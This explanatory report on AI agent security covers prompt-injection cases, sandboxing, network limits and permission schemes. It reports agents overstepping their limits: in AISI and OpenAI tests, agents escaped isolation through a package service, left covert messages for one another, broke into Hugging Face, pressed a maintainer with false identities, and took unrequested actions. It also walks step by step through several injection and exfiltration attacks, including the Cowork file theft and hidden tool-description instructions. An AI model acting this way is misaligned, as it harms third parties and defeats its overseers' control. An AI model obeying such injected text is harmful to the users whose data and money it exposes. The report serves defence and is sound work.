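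The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and reports that version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January, fixed it. The control page now asks the user to confirm before it connects to a new gateway. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) reports that the attack worked even on installations that accepted connections only from the local machine, which many owners would have considered safe.

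Claude Code had a similar problem with input that seemed local. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a project to review a proposed change. The project contains a settings file with a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read the settings and ran the attacker's command while starting up, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder.

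Anthropic fixed all three flaws by waiting until the user accepts before reading or running project settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening for local connections with the same suspicion as a request from the internet. Even with this fix, a developer who accepts without looking at the settings file may still run the attacker's command.

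### When the model is only the first step

Many attacks combine hostile text with conventional software flaws. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025. The team gained control of the hosting environment in both, even though companies' stricter reviews and higher stakes might be expected to make commercial products safer than open-source ones.

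The first product was an assistant that helps developers fix bugs reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. When a project's owner tags a bug report, the assistant reads it, looks through the code and proposes a repair. Anyone allowed to file a report could attack the assistant. The testers put instructions inside a link with no visible text, so the owner saw an ordinary report while the assistant also read the instructions.

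The instructions were for the assistant to use its terminal tool, which accepted only certain commands. The developers had allowed `find`, which searches for files, and had banned its option for running other programs, but they had missed a second option that does almost the same thing. The testers used that option to open a connection from the assistant's container to their own server. From the container, they could reach storage that held copies of other projects using the assistant.

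A model that ignored the hidden text would have stopped this attack. However, the assistant was open to the public and replied in detail even to failed injections, so an attacker could practise on a private project until one worked. Once an injection succeeded, the damage depended entirely on the command filter, the container's network access and its access to storage. The company could have fixed all of these without changing the model.

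The second product let customers build their own agents. Its tool builder had a debugging page where a customer could run any Python code on the company's servers without involving the model. The testers also asked the model to write and run code that would give them control. Although the model flagged that the code might be unsafe, it wrote and ran it. Inside the container, the testers found certificates, internal addresses and data left over from earlier sessions.

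These two tests show that commercial review processes can miss elementary flaws, though two tests are too few to show how common such flaws are. The developers' explanations suggest why the flaws were missed. They assumed the cloud systems would be safe for agents because those systems had hosted other applications safely, but the earlier applications didn't write and run new code in response to text from strangers.

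### Tools, plugins and skills from outside

Few companies write every tool their agents use. The accounts assistant might get its bank connection from one supplier and its invoice reader from another. It might also load a skill file, which contains written instructions for one kind of task and sometimes code. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard.

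A compromised tool can both run malicious code and return text that acts as a prompt injection once it enters the model's context, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

Version pinning and digital signatures are established defences against malicious code. Pinning fixes the exact version of a component, so a malicious update doesn't install automatically. A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. Anthropic points out that neither addresses hostile text. For example, a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and then fetch a README (a project's introductory file) that an attacker wrote and that the connector's signature doesn't cover.

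The hostile text can also be in the tool's own description. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with an MCP tool that supposedly added two numbers. The description, which the model reads but users rarely see in full, contained instructions for the agent to read the user's private keys and pass them to the tool as an extra input. The attack did not depend on any flaw in the code that did the addition. In a related demonstration, the tool's description was harmless when the user approved the tool and became hostile later.

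That second trick is easier when a tool runs on someone else's server. A locally installed tool stays the same until somebody updates it, and a company can read its code. The provider of a remote tool, or an attacker who has broken into the provider's server, can change what the tool does after the company approves it. The agent's software could store a fingerprint of the approved description and ask for approval again if the description changes. But a fingerprint can't cover the tool's replies, because they differ from one request to the next.

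Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and recommends testing any others with fake data first. Such a test is worth doing, but it reveals little if the tool's owner is waiting for real data before attacking. Removing a bad tool may not be enough if its text is already in the agent's stored memory.

### What the usual security tools miss

Code review and static analysis (using software to examine a program without running it) work best on flaws that fit in a few lines. The OpenClaw flaw was spread across three files. One accepted the gateway address, another started the connection and the third sent the token. depthfirst notes that each operation is safe in isolation, so a reviewer who checked the files one at a time could reasonably have passed all three.

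Agents make this harder because the model's decisions affect which parts of the program run. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing system that maps an agent's components and looks for routes from outside input to dangerous operations. The system then tries each route on the running agent in a conversation of several turns. It found and triggered 44 flaws in five popular coding agents, taking about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve now have CVE numbers.

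Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens with two earlier tools. Agent Audit is a static analyser, and AgentFuzz attacks the running agent with single prompts.

| Agent audited | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 confirmed flaws | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 confirmed flaws | 0 | 3 |

Agent Audit reported dummy keys in Langflow's test files as leaked credentials. AgentFuzz produced 30 test messages for Aider, but none reached a dangerous operation. AgentLens's developers ran this comparison, so its lead may be smaller in independent tests. AgentLens missed five of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, and Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, found at most two of the 20.

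Only some of the twelve catalogued flaws are clearly ordinary software flaws. In one, the coding agent Roo-Code sends a login code over an unencrypted connection, which any web developer would know how to fix. But in at least six of the twelve, the agent follows hostile text in a README, a coding standard, a code comment or a tool's reply. The catalogue classes most of these as code injection, although they are prompt injections. Roo-Code's developers can restrict what the agent may do after reading such text, but they can't patch the model's tendency to obey it, so a CVE number doesn't guarantee that a complete fix is possible.

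Dependency auditing compares a company's installed components with lists of known flaws. After the disclosure in February 2026, it would have flagged an old copy of OpenClaw. It can't flag a flaw that nobody has reported or a hostile sentence in a new skill file. Each owner of an OpenClaw installation has to install the update that fixes the flaw. The update doesn't cancel a stolen token, so depthfirst advises owners to replace any token that may have leaked.

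Formal verification offers the strongest assurance, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, but the proof covers only what the specification includes. Even a correct proof that no command can escape OpenClaw's sandbox would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker used a valid administrator token to switch the sandbox off. Eykholt and colleagues found formal verification listed among OpenClaw's defences, but they couldn't tell what it had covered because the repository with the details was no longer available.

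### Who has to fix what?

For most of these flaws, it is fairly clear who can make the repair:

| Flaw | Who can repair it | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's leaked token | OpenClaw's maintainers | Owners install the update and replace their tokens |
| Claude Code's early hook | Anthropic, as the agent's builder | Developers read a project's settings before trusting it |
| The GitHub assistant's command filter and container | The company that builds and hosts it | Project owners limit which code it can access |
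| Hostile text from a remote tool | The tool's provider, if it controls the text | The deploying company narrows permissions or removes the tool, and the model developer trains for resistance |

It is harder to say who has a duty to act, especially for the last row. In cloud computing, the standard answer is shared responsibility, in which the provider secures the data centres and underlying systems and the customer secures what it runs on them. This works reasonably well because the two sides control different components. An agent's failure can involve every party's component at once. When the accounts assistant mails out the contracts, the tool provider has delivered the hostile text, the model has followed it, the agent's software has carried out the call, and the company has granted the permission, so each party can point to another that could have prevented the loss.

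The Frontier Model Forum proposes dividing responsibility for agent security among several groups. Model developers should work on resistance to prompt injection and help others build safeguards. Deployers, the organisations that offer an agent to users, should handle sandboxing, least privilege and monitoring. Users decide how much access to grant, and the websites that agents visit may be able to check an agent's authority. The brief also defines a group of "tooling and harness providers", who supply tools and the software that runs the agent loop, but gives them no duties. This group includes OpenClaw's maintainers and most MCP tool developers, so the omission covers much of what went wrong in the cases above.

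Eykholt and colleagues are more critical of developers, who in their experience often leave security to the model, through vaguely worded prompts, or to users who can't assess the risk. The GitHub assistant's developers told them that a user who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but the user in the test couldn't see the instructions. Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to supply hardened sandboxes that developers can add without being security experts.

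Someone should be responsible for a flaw only if they can see it and change the component that causes it. A clerk who uses an agent can't inspect the container it runs in, and a model developer can't fix a flaw in another company's login page. Most of the work of fixing conventional flaws therefore falls to the agent's builder and host. The company deploying the agent still has to install updates and choose the agent's tools and permissions carefully.

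### Where NIST's work stands

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began collecting evidence on agent security in January 2026 through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the inquiry that Perplexity answered. The request acknowledges that agents share some risks with other software, such as faulty authentication, but sets those aside to concentrate on new ones that come from the model, including indirect prompt injection, hidden backdoors and models that pursue the wrong goal. This sensibly avoids duplicating NIST's existing guidance on ordinary software security, but a developer who reads only the agent guidance could overlook the kind of flaw that exposed OpenClaw's users.

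*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. NIST had by then started a programme to promote standards. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported in February that the programme would cover security, identity and the ability of agents to work together. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page, NIST plans to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols.

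The NIST centre in charge, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), issued ten voluntary practices in October with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It covers agents that break their limits without anyone instructing them to, so its definition of an incident excludes an agent that obeys a fraudster's email.

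Later that month, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and possible defences against them, meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. It is open for comment until 18 December. For now, a company that buys an agent has to agree with its suppliers who will fix which flaws, and how quickly.

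## What do sandboxes and network limits guarantee, and where do they fail?

Attackers will find some flaws before suppliers fix them, however quickly suppliers work. Until a flaw is fixed, a sandbox limits the damage by restricting which files, processes and networks the agent's programs can reach, provided that the sandbox has no flaw of its own and nothing valuable is exposed inside it. In three well-documented failures in 2026, the problem came through a connection that somebody had deliberately left open.

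### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and send data. Types of sandbox differ mainly in how much separates the agent's code from the kernel of the host, the computer running the sandbox.

A process sandbox provides the weakest separation between the agent's program and the host. The program runs on the host as usual, but the operating system restricts which folders and network destinations it can use. The sandbox adds very little delay and is easy to set up. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that because the program still uses the host's kernel, a flaw in that kernel could let the program escape.

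A container gives a program its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network, but shares the host's kernel. How much it protects depends on its configuration, and one with access to the user's home folder and the whole internet protects very little. A tool called gVisor strengthens containers by handling most of the program's kernel requests itself, so malicious code has to break gVisor before it can attack the host's kernel. Pure calculation runs at about the same speed under gVisor, but simple kernel requests take about twice as long, and opening and closing many files can be 10 to 200 times slower.

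A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or in the devices it simulates to reach the host. VMs usually use more memory and take longer to start, although Firecracker, a stripped-down version, starts in under 125 milliseconds.

Even a strong sandbox does not restrict programs that run outside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the agent's shell commands and any programs they start, but the agent's file-editing tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the host. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore advises against relying on the built-in sandbox alone when nobody is watching, and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a stricter process sandbox, a container or a VM.

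### Files, keys and network connections

A sandboxed agent can't do much without files. The usual way to provide them is to mount a folder, which makes the folder visible inside the sandbox. The accounts assistant might get a read-only mount of the purchase orders and a writable folder for its reports. Read-only access prevents changes but not leaks, and code folders often contain passwords and access keys in configuration files. Anthropic suggests copying in only the files the task needs. It also describes overlays, which store the agent's changes in a separate layer so a person can inspect them before applying or discarding them.

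Keys and passwords can stay outside the sandbox. The agent sends a request without a key to a proxy, a program that passes traffic on, and the proxy adds the key, so the agent never has a key to leak. In Anthropic's internal exercise with the employee's cloud credentials, this setup would have left Claude with none to send. But a deceived agent can still use the key through the proxy. An accounts assistant that never sees the bank's key can order a payment to a fraudster unless the proxy also checks the payee.

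Egress control limits where the agent can send data. In the strictest common arrangement, the container's only network connection is through a proxy, which forwards traffic only to addresses on an allowlist. The proxy in Anthropic's process sandbox normally checks only the site name that the program supplies, because the rest of the traffic is encrypted. It can't inspect what the program does at the site, and a program can sometimes disguise its real destination. A proxy that decrypts and inspects every request avoids both problems, but it takes more work to run because the programs in the sandbox have to trust its certificate.

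Sandboxes and network limits do not keep information from the company that runs the model. Anthropic points out that the files Claude reads go to that company with or without a sandbox.

### Limits on time, spending and computation

An agent can also do harm by using too many resources, which may happen because it gets stuck in a loop or because an attacker sends it work that never ends. Anthropic's example of a hardened container allows two gigabytes of memory, two processor cores and 100 processes, so that one runaway program can't exhaust the host. These caps don't limit the bill for the model, because the model usually runs on someone else's computers.

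That bill can grow faster than the number of steps, because each round of the agent loop sends the whole earlier context again. If every round adds d tokens, then n rounds process

d + 2d + … + nd = d × n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. With 1,000 tokens per round, 20 rounds process 210,000 tokens and 200 rounds process 20.1 million. Ten times as many rounds therefore mean about 96 times as much text. Providers often charge less for text they have just processed, which softens the effect on the bill.

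A developer can set a maximum number of rounds, a deadline and a budget. The software that runs the agent's loop, or the proxy that carries requests to the model, should enforce these limits. Limits per session aren't enough, because a fraudster can send a thousand invoices, each of which starts a new session that stays within its own budget.

A total budget stops that, but once the fraudster has used it up, the assistant can't pay anyone. The company could reserve part of the budget for known suppliers. The company also has to plan for interrupted tasks. If the deadline arrives after the assistant submits a payment but before it records the confirmation, the next session should check with the bank before trying again.

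### Three designs from one company

Anthropic has published the designs it uses for three products. They show how much usefulness each kind of isolation costs.

| Product | Where the agent loop runs | What the agent can reach | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when it runs code | Anthropic's servers, with code in a gVisor container | Temporary files, and any services the user connects | No access to the user's own files, and no lasting workspace |
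| Claude Code | The user's computer, with shell commands in a process sandbox | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, and no network by default | The user must be able to judge requests for exceptions |
| Cowork, original design | Inside a VM on the user's computer | Folders the user selects, and any services the user connects | If the VM failed to start, nothing worked |
| Cowork, later design | The user's computer, with code in a VM | The same folders and services | Some tools no longer run inside the VM |

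claude.ai is the most contained because its code never runs on the user's computer. The main security task is to protect Anthropic's servers and keep customers apart, which is ordinary work for a cloud company.

Claude Code would be much less useful without access to the developer's own files and tools. At launch it asked for permission before every write, command or network connection, and users soon stopped paying attention. A process sandbox later cut these prompts by 84%, because the agent can work inside it without asking. But a program outside the sandbox can still grant exceptions, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless click may let a command run without protection.

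Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to know what a shell command will do. In the original design, nothing inside or outside the VM could grant the agent an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the VM so that Claude could still respond and help with repairs when the VM failed. It also moved local MCP servers out, because they were hard to audit inside the VM and often needed to work with other programs on the computer.

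The VM still contains any code that the agent runs, so Anthropic considers the loss of security from moving the loop minimal. However, according to an Anthropic support page, file reads and writes and web fetches now take place on the computer itself, where the application's own permission system checks them. A flaw in that system could expose files that the VM would have hidden. On the Pro and Max plans, Anthropic now limits this local design to tasks started on the device before 6 October 2026.

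In Anthropic's experience, established components such as hypervisors and gVisor, which attackers and researchers have tested for years, have held up well, while the parts Anthropic built itself have failed. Cowork's network filter, for example, had a serious weakness at launch.

### How files left Cowork through an allowed address

In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, a security company showed how an attacker could steal files from it. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the attack on a user who had connected a folder of confidential property documents:

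1. The user adds a document found online, which claims to teach Claude how to analyse property files. It contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder, and Claude reads the document.
3. Claude follows the hidden instructions and sends a file from the folder to Anthropic's file-storage service, using the attacker's key.
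4. The network filter checks the destination. Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic, so the address is on the allowlist and the filter lets the request through.
5. The file arrives in the attacker's account, where the attacker can read it.

Nobody had to approve any of these steps. The stolen file included financial figures and partial social security numbers. PromptArmor used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but a similar attack worked on the more resistant Opus 4.5. The researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in claude.ai, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic had told Cowork's users to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor agreed with Simon Willison that this was unfair to ask of people who aren't programmers.

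The VM worked as intended throughout, and the filter enforced its rule, but the rule was too broad. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of places that Claude could safely contact. It now thinks of each entry as granting every function available at that address. Here, permission to contact Anthropic's service included permission to upload files to any account there.

To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the VM that intercepts traffic to its service and accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so it rejects a key supplied by an attacker. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. The proxy has to be in the VM because requests from Cowork look like any other customer's when they reach the servers. But code that gained full control of the VM might be able to tamper with the proxy. Anthropic notes that only two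 of the VM's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the VM's kernel and would survive such a takeover.

The same problem can arise at any address where strangers can open accounts. Suppose the accounts assistant's allowlist includes a file-sharing site that several suppliers use. A fraudster can open an account there, and the filter will allow the assistant to upload the contracts to it. A safe rule would have to specify the account and the operation as well as the site, for example "download from these four suppliers' folders". Somebody has to write such a rule for every service on the list and revise it when the service adds a function.

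### When the agents already had the access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July 2026 that involved no sandbox escape. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that seven models had been given challenges to solve in simulated computer networks. The agents ran in virtual machines, but AISI had given them access to the open internet so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

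In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

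The VMs protected AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to escape from them. But they did not protect the project's maintainer, whom agents could reach through a connection that AISI had opened. AISI's other evaluations already had finer network controls, and AISI now requires a justification for granting any internet access.

Going by the figures, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, but that isn't a general rate of misbehaviour. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. Some tasks also contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve them within the rules, although agents overstepped in some correctly configured runs too. AISI hadn't specifically told the agents to stay within bounds on the internet, and it doesn't yet know how far they understood that their targets were real.

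### When the isolation itself failed

The isolation failed at OpenAI that month. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the environment for its hacking tests as "highly isolated". The agents had no internet access, and their only network route led to an internal service for installing software packages. That service could reach the internet because it had to fetch the packages.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to gain internet access. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although most of them were supposed to work alone. Once online, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for solutions to their test. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

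Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox before use. The weak point was the package service, which was reachable from inside the sandbox and connected to the outside world. This made the service part of the boundary. A service that stores, processes and fetches many kinds of software is far too large to meet Anderson's third requirement, complete testing.

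The service's history also shows that a repair achieves little if the network layout stays the same. OpenAI reports that heavy use by the agents caused an outage on 4 July. Limits on each agent's traffic might have protected the service. The security team closed a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, but by 8 July agents had found another way through it to the internet. OpenAI has since been redesigning its networks so that breaking into one service no longer gives access to the internet or to other internal systems.

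The agents' persistence made the incident worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. The agents most responsible had also used exceptionally high reasoning effort. A tighter limit on effort might have ended some of those runs before the agents turned to other companies' systems.

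OpenAI had run the test without many of the safeguards in its public products. When it later measured the same tendency with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That's strong evidence for model-level defences, and a reason not to assume that ordinary customers face the same risk. But these defences only reduce how often agents try, so the sandbox still has to contain the remaining attempts.

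### What the NCSC recommends

In August, after these incidents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that run highly autonomous agents. Formal guidance will replace it. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC warns against relying solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because these can be bypassed or prove insufficient where the risks are high.

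The OpenAI and AISI incidents arguably don't show such safeguards failing, because both organisations had removed them on purpose. But Cowork was a released product, and its model still followed the hidden instructions. The NCSC also allows for low-risk uses. It advises organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept, and to add controls when a failure would do more harm than they will accept.

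Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a four-level scale for network restrictions. At the lowest level, the agent can connect to anything, much as AISI's agents could. At the highest, it has no external connection and uses a locally hosted model. This removes even the connection to the model's provider, which the Cowork attack used. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without isolation, to one on dedicated hardware.

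Few companies will need the top level. For the rest, the NCSC recommends blocking connections by default, allowing only the necessary ones, and using proxies that can interpret a service's requests and hold unusual ones for approval. It also favours short-lived credentials, supplied through a proxy where possible. For the riskiest work, it recommends a disconnected environment with all tools and information downloaded in advance. With that setup, OpenAI's agents would not have needed a live package service.

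The NCSC expects agents to find some weaknesses in their sandboxes, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular configuration checks. It also says organisations should be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Stopping the agent's own program may not be enough, because commands it has already started may keep running. The NCSC advises being able to cut both the network and the agent's link to its model, which the agent needs to continue its loop.

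### Damage inside the boundary

Even a perfect sandbox permits whatever its owner has allowed. If the accounts assistant can write to a folder of invoices, it can ruin them. Cowork has a setting that lets the agent write files but not delete them. The agent can still destroy a document by replacing its contents. Backups and overlays make such damage reversible, but only if somebody notices it.

An agent can also cause harm outside the sandbox through the files it writes. A coding agent may plant a malicious line in a program that a developer later runs on an unprotected computer. Anthropic warns that an agent able to write to Claude Code's configuration files could leave commands there that run outside the sandbox at the next launch. Claude Code's process sandbox automatically blocks writes to several of these files. On Linux, however, it lists the files to block only at the start, so it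 misses those in projects that the agent creates or downloads later. Anthropic advises users to review writable folders after an unattended run.

Permitted services are harder to protect, because an agent's actions through them are often irreversible and take effect on someone else's computers. Suppose the accounts assistant runs in a VM that can connect only to its model, the company's mail server and the bank. The fraudster's invoice arrives through the mail server, the contracts leave the same way, and the payment goes to the bank. The VM has kept the rest of the company's network safe, but closing either connection would stop the assistant from doing its job. Any protection for the contracts and the money has to come from rules about which messages and payments the assistant may send.

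## What should an agent be permitted to do, and on whose authority?

When the accounts assistant sends an email or a payment, the mail server and the bank check its login. The login is valid whether the clerk's request or the fraudster's invoice led to the action, so both systems accept the action. Engineers knew of this problem decades before language models and call a program in this position a confused deputy.

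### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system folder, so the engineers had given it permission to write there, and the same folder held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging notes. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to change that file, even though the customer did not.

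The code had been correct when the engineers wrote it, and Hardy found no simple check that would fix it. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the customer's own folder, because customers had good reasons to name some of those files. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files unprotected. The underlying problem was that the compiler had one authority from the customer and another from the engineers, and no way to indicate which it was using. The engineers added a way to choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

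Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A customer without access to the billing records has no capability for those records and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

The accounts assistant is in the same position as the compiler. The fraudster can't log in to the bank but can write an account number in an invoice, and the assistant has the authority to pay it. If the payment tool accepted only company-issued references to registered supplier accounts, the assistant couldn't use the number in the invoice to pay an unregistered account, though it might still pay the wrong supplier.

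Siu and colleagues define the problem for agents more narrowly. If R is the set of permitted pairs of user (or agent) and resource, a confused-deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for which

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the agent can. Checking the employee's permissions as well as the agent's prevents this. It doesn't prevent a prompt injection from causing a fraudulent payment if the clerk who started the task is allowed to pay suppliers. They therefore count prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which text from an untrusted source causes the agent to act with the user's authority.

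### An identity for the agent

If the assistant logs in as the clerk, the bank's records show the clerk making every payment. The company can't block the assistant without locking out the clerk, and the assistant has all the clerk's permissions, including many that paying invoices doesn't require. Giving the assistant a single powerful account of its own would let the company block it separately, but anyone who can give it a task could then use that account's permissions, as in the salary example.

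The company needs to know both which agent is acting and for whom. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a scheme that would handle the paper supplier's invoice like this:

1. The clerk's request creates a task. The software represents it as a token, a digital pass tied to the clerk and the running agent, which states what the task is for.
2. To read the purchase order, the software exchanges the task token for a narrower one that soon expires and works only for reading order files.
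3. To pay, it exchanges the task token for another short-lived one that works only for payments at the bank.
4. The log connects the payment to the clerk, the agent and the task.

Like the keys held by a proxy, these tokens can stay out of the model's context. An action then goes through only if it falls within three sets of permissions at once:

permitted = clerk's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

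The salary request fails because the employee lacks access. A hidden instruction to search the contracts fails if the task covers only purchase orders and payments. But the fraudulent payment succeeds, even with a token limited to one payment, unless the task's permissions also specify which account may receive the money.

Anthropic uses part of this scheme in Cowork. The user's credentials stay in the computer's own password store, and the virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for one session. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's login. Anthropic hasn't settled whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend of the two.

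Tokens should expire quickly because emergency measures are often incomplete. Whoever responds to an incident has to stop the task and also revoke the token because, as OpenAI points out, stopping a task may leave a token valid at another service, and revoking a token doesn't stop work already under way.

### When nobody knows in advance what the task needs

Exact permissions are harder to write for an agent than for a program that does the same thing every night, because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, and some of them may surprise the person who gave it the task. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means entering a contract, which nobody asked it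 to do.

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The user wanted the classes but hadn't approved the method. Tighter permissions on the user's side might not have helped, since the assistant needed to use the booking system. The gym's system could have blocked one customer's assistant from altering another customer's place.

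Agents can request far more access than a task needs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude requested a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The auto-mode classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the request.

Granting an agent every permission a task might need gives an attacker more to use, but granting too few leads to constant requests for exceptions. OpenAI recommends starting with narrow permissions, pausing when a task needs more, and granting any extra access for a limited time. That is sensible, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever decides about the extra access.

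### Two rules about combining powers

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He argues that vendors can protect their own products, usually by closing the route through which data escapes, but can't protect users who combine tools from different makers. A single tool can also combine all three, such as a GitHub connector that could read public bug reports anyone might have written, open private projects and publish changes.

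Willison considers external communication the easiest of the three to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts it by limiting outgoing network requests. Injected text can still make an answer wrong, but attackers have fewer ways to extract data.

Designers can easily overlook a way for data to get out, though. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Claude's tool for reading web pages. The tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and could follow links on pages it had already opened, but it could not open addresses that Claude had made up. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links in order. The site's owner could read the name from the record of visits. Anthropic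 has since stopped the tool from following such links.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

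If an agent needs all three, a person must approve its actions or there must be some other reliable check. The table applies both rules to versions of the accounts assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read any email, search contracts, send email and pay | Forbidden | Needs supervision | The whole attack |
| Read any email and search contracts, but only draft messages and payments | Allowed | Allowed | The clerk approves a false account number |
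| Read email from verified suppliers only, search contracts, send email and pay | Allowed | Allowed | A fraudster takes over a supplier's mailbox |
| Read any email and pay, with no private data | Allowed | Needs supervision if the bank counts as a sensitive system | A payment to the fraudster |
| Read any email and reschedule deliveries, with no private data | Allowed | Allowed if the delivery calendar doesn't count as sensitive | A hostile email cancels the deliveries |

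The fourth row shows what Meta's rule adds. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison praised the rule for covering harmful changes, which the trifecta leaves out. He soon added that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to anything sensitive. This reservation applies to the last row. A company could close the gap by treating every system it would mind losing as sensitive, but then the rule would require supervision for most useful agents.

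The rule allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could research suppliers on the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The switch has to be one-way, because any hostile text from the web is still in the context. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges. The assistant in the third row could still delete the wrong folder with no attacker involved.

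### How a weak agent borrows a strong one's powers

When work is split among several agents, each agent can satisfy both rules while the agents together have a forbidden combination of powers. Suppose one agent reads supplier email and can do nothing else, another makes payments and never sees email, and a coordinator passes work between them. The email agent opens the fraudulent invoice and reports that the supplier has changed banks. The coordinator then asks the payment agent to pay the new account, and it does so with a valid credential.

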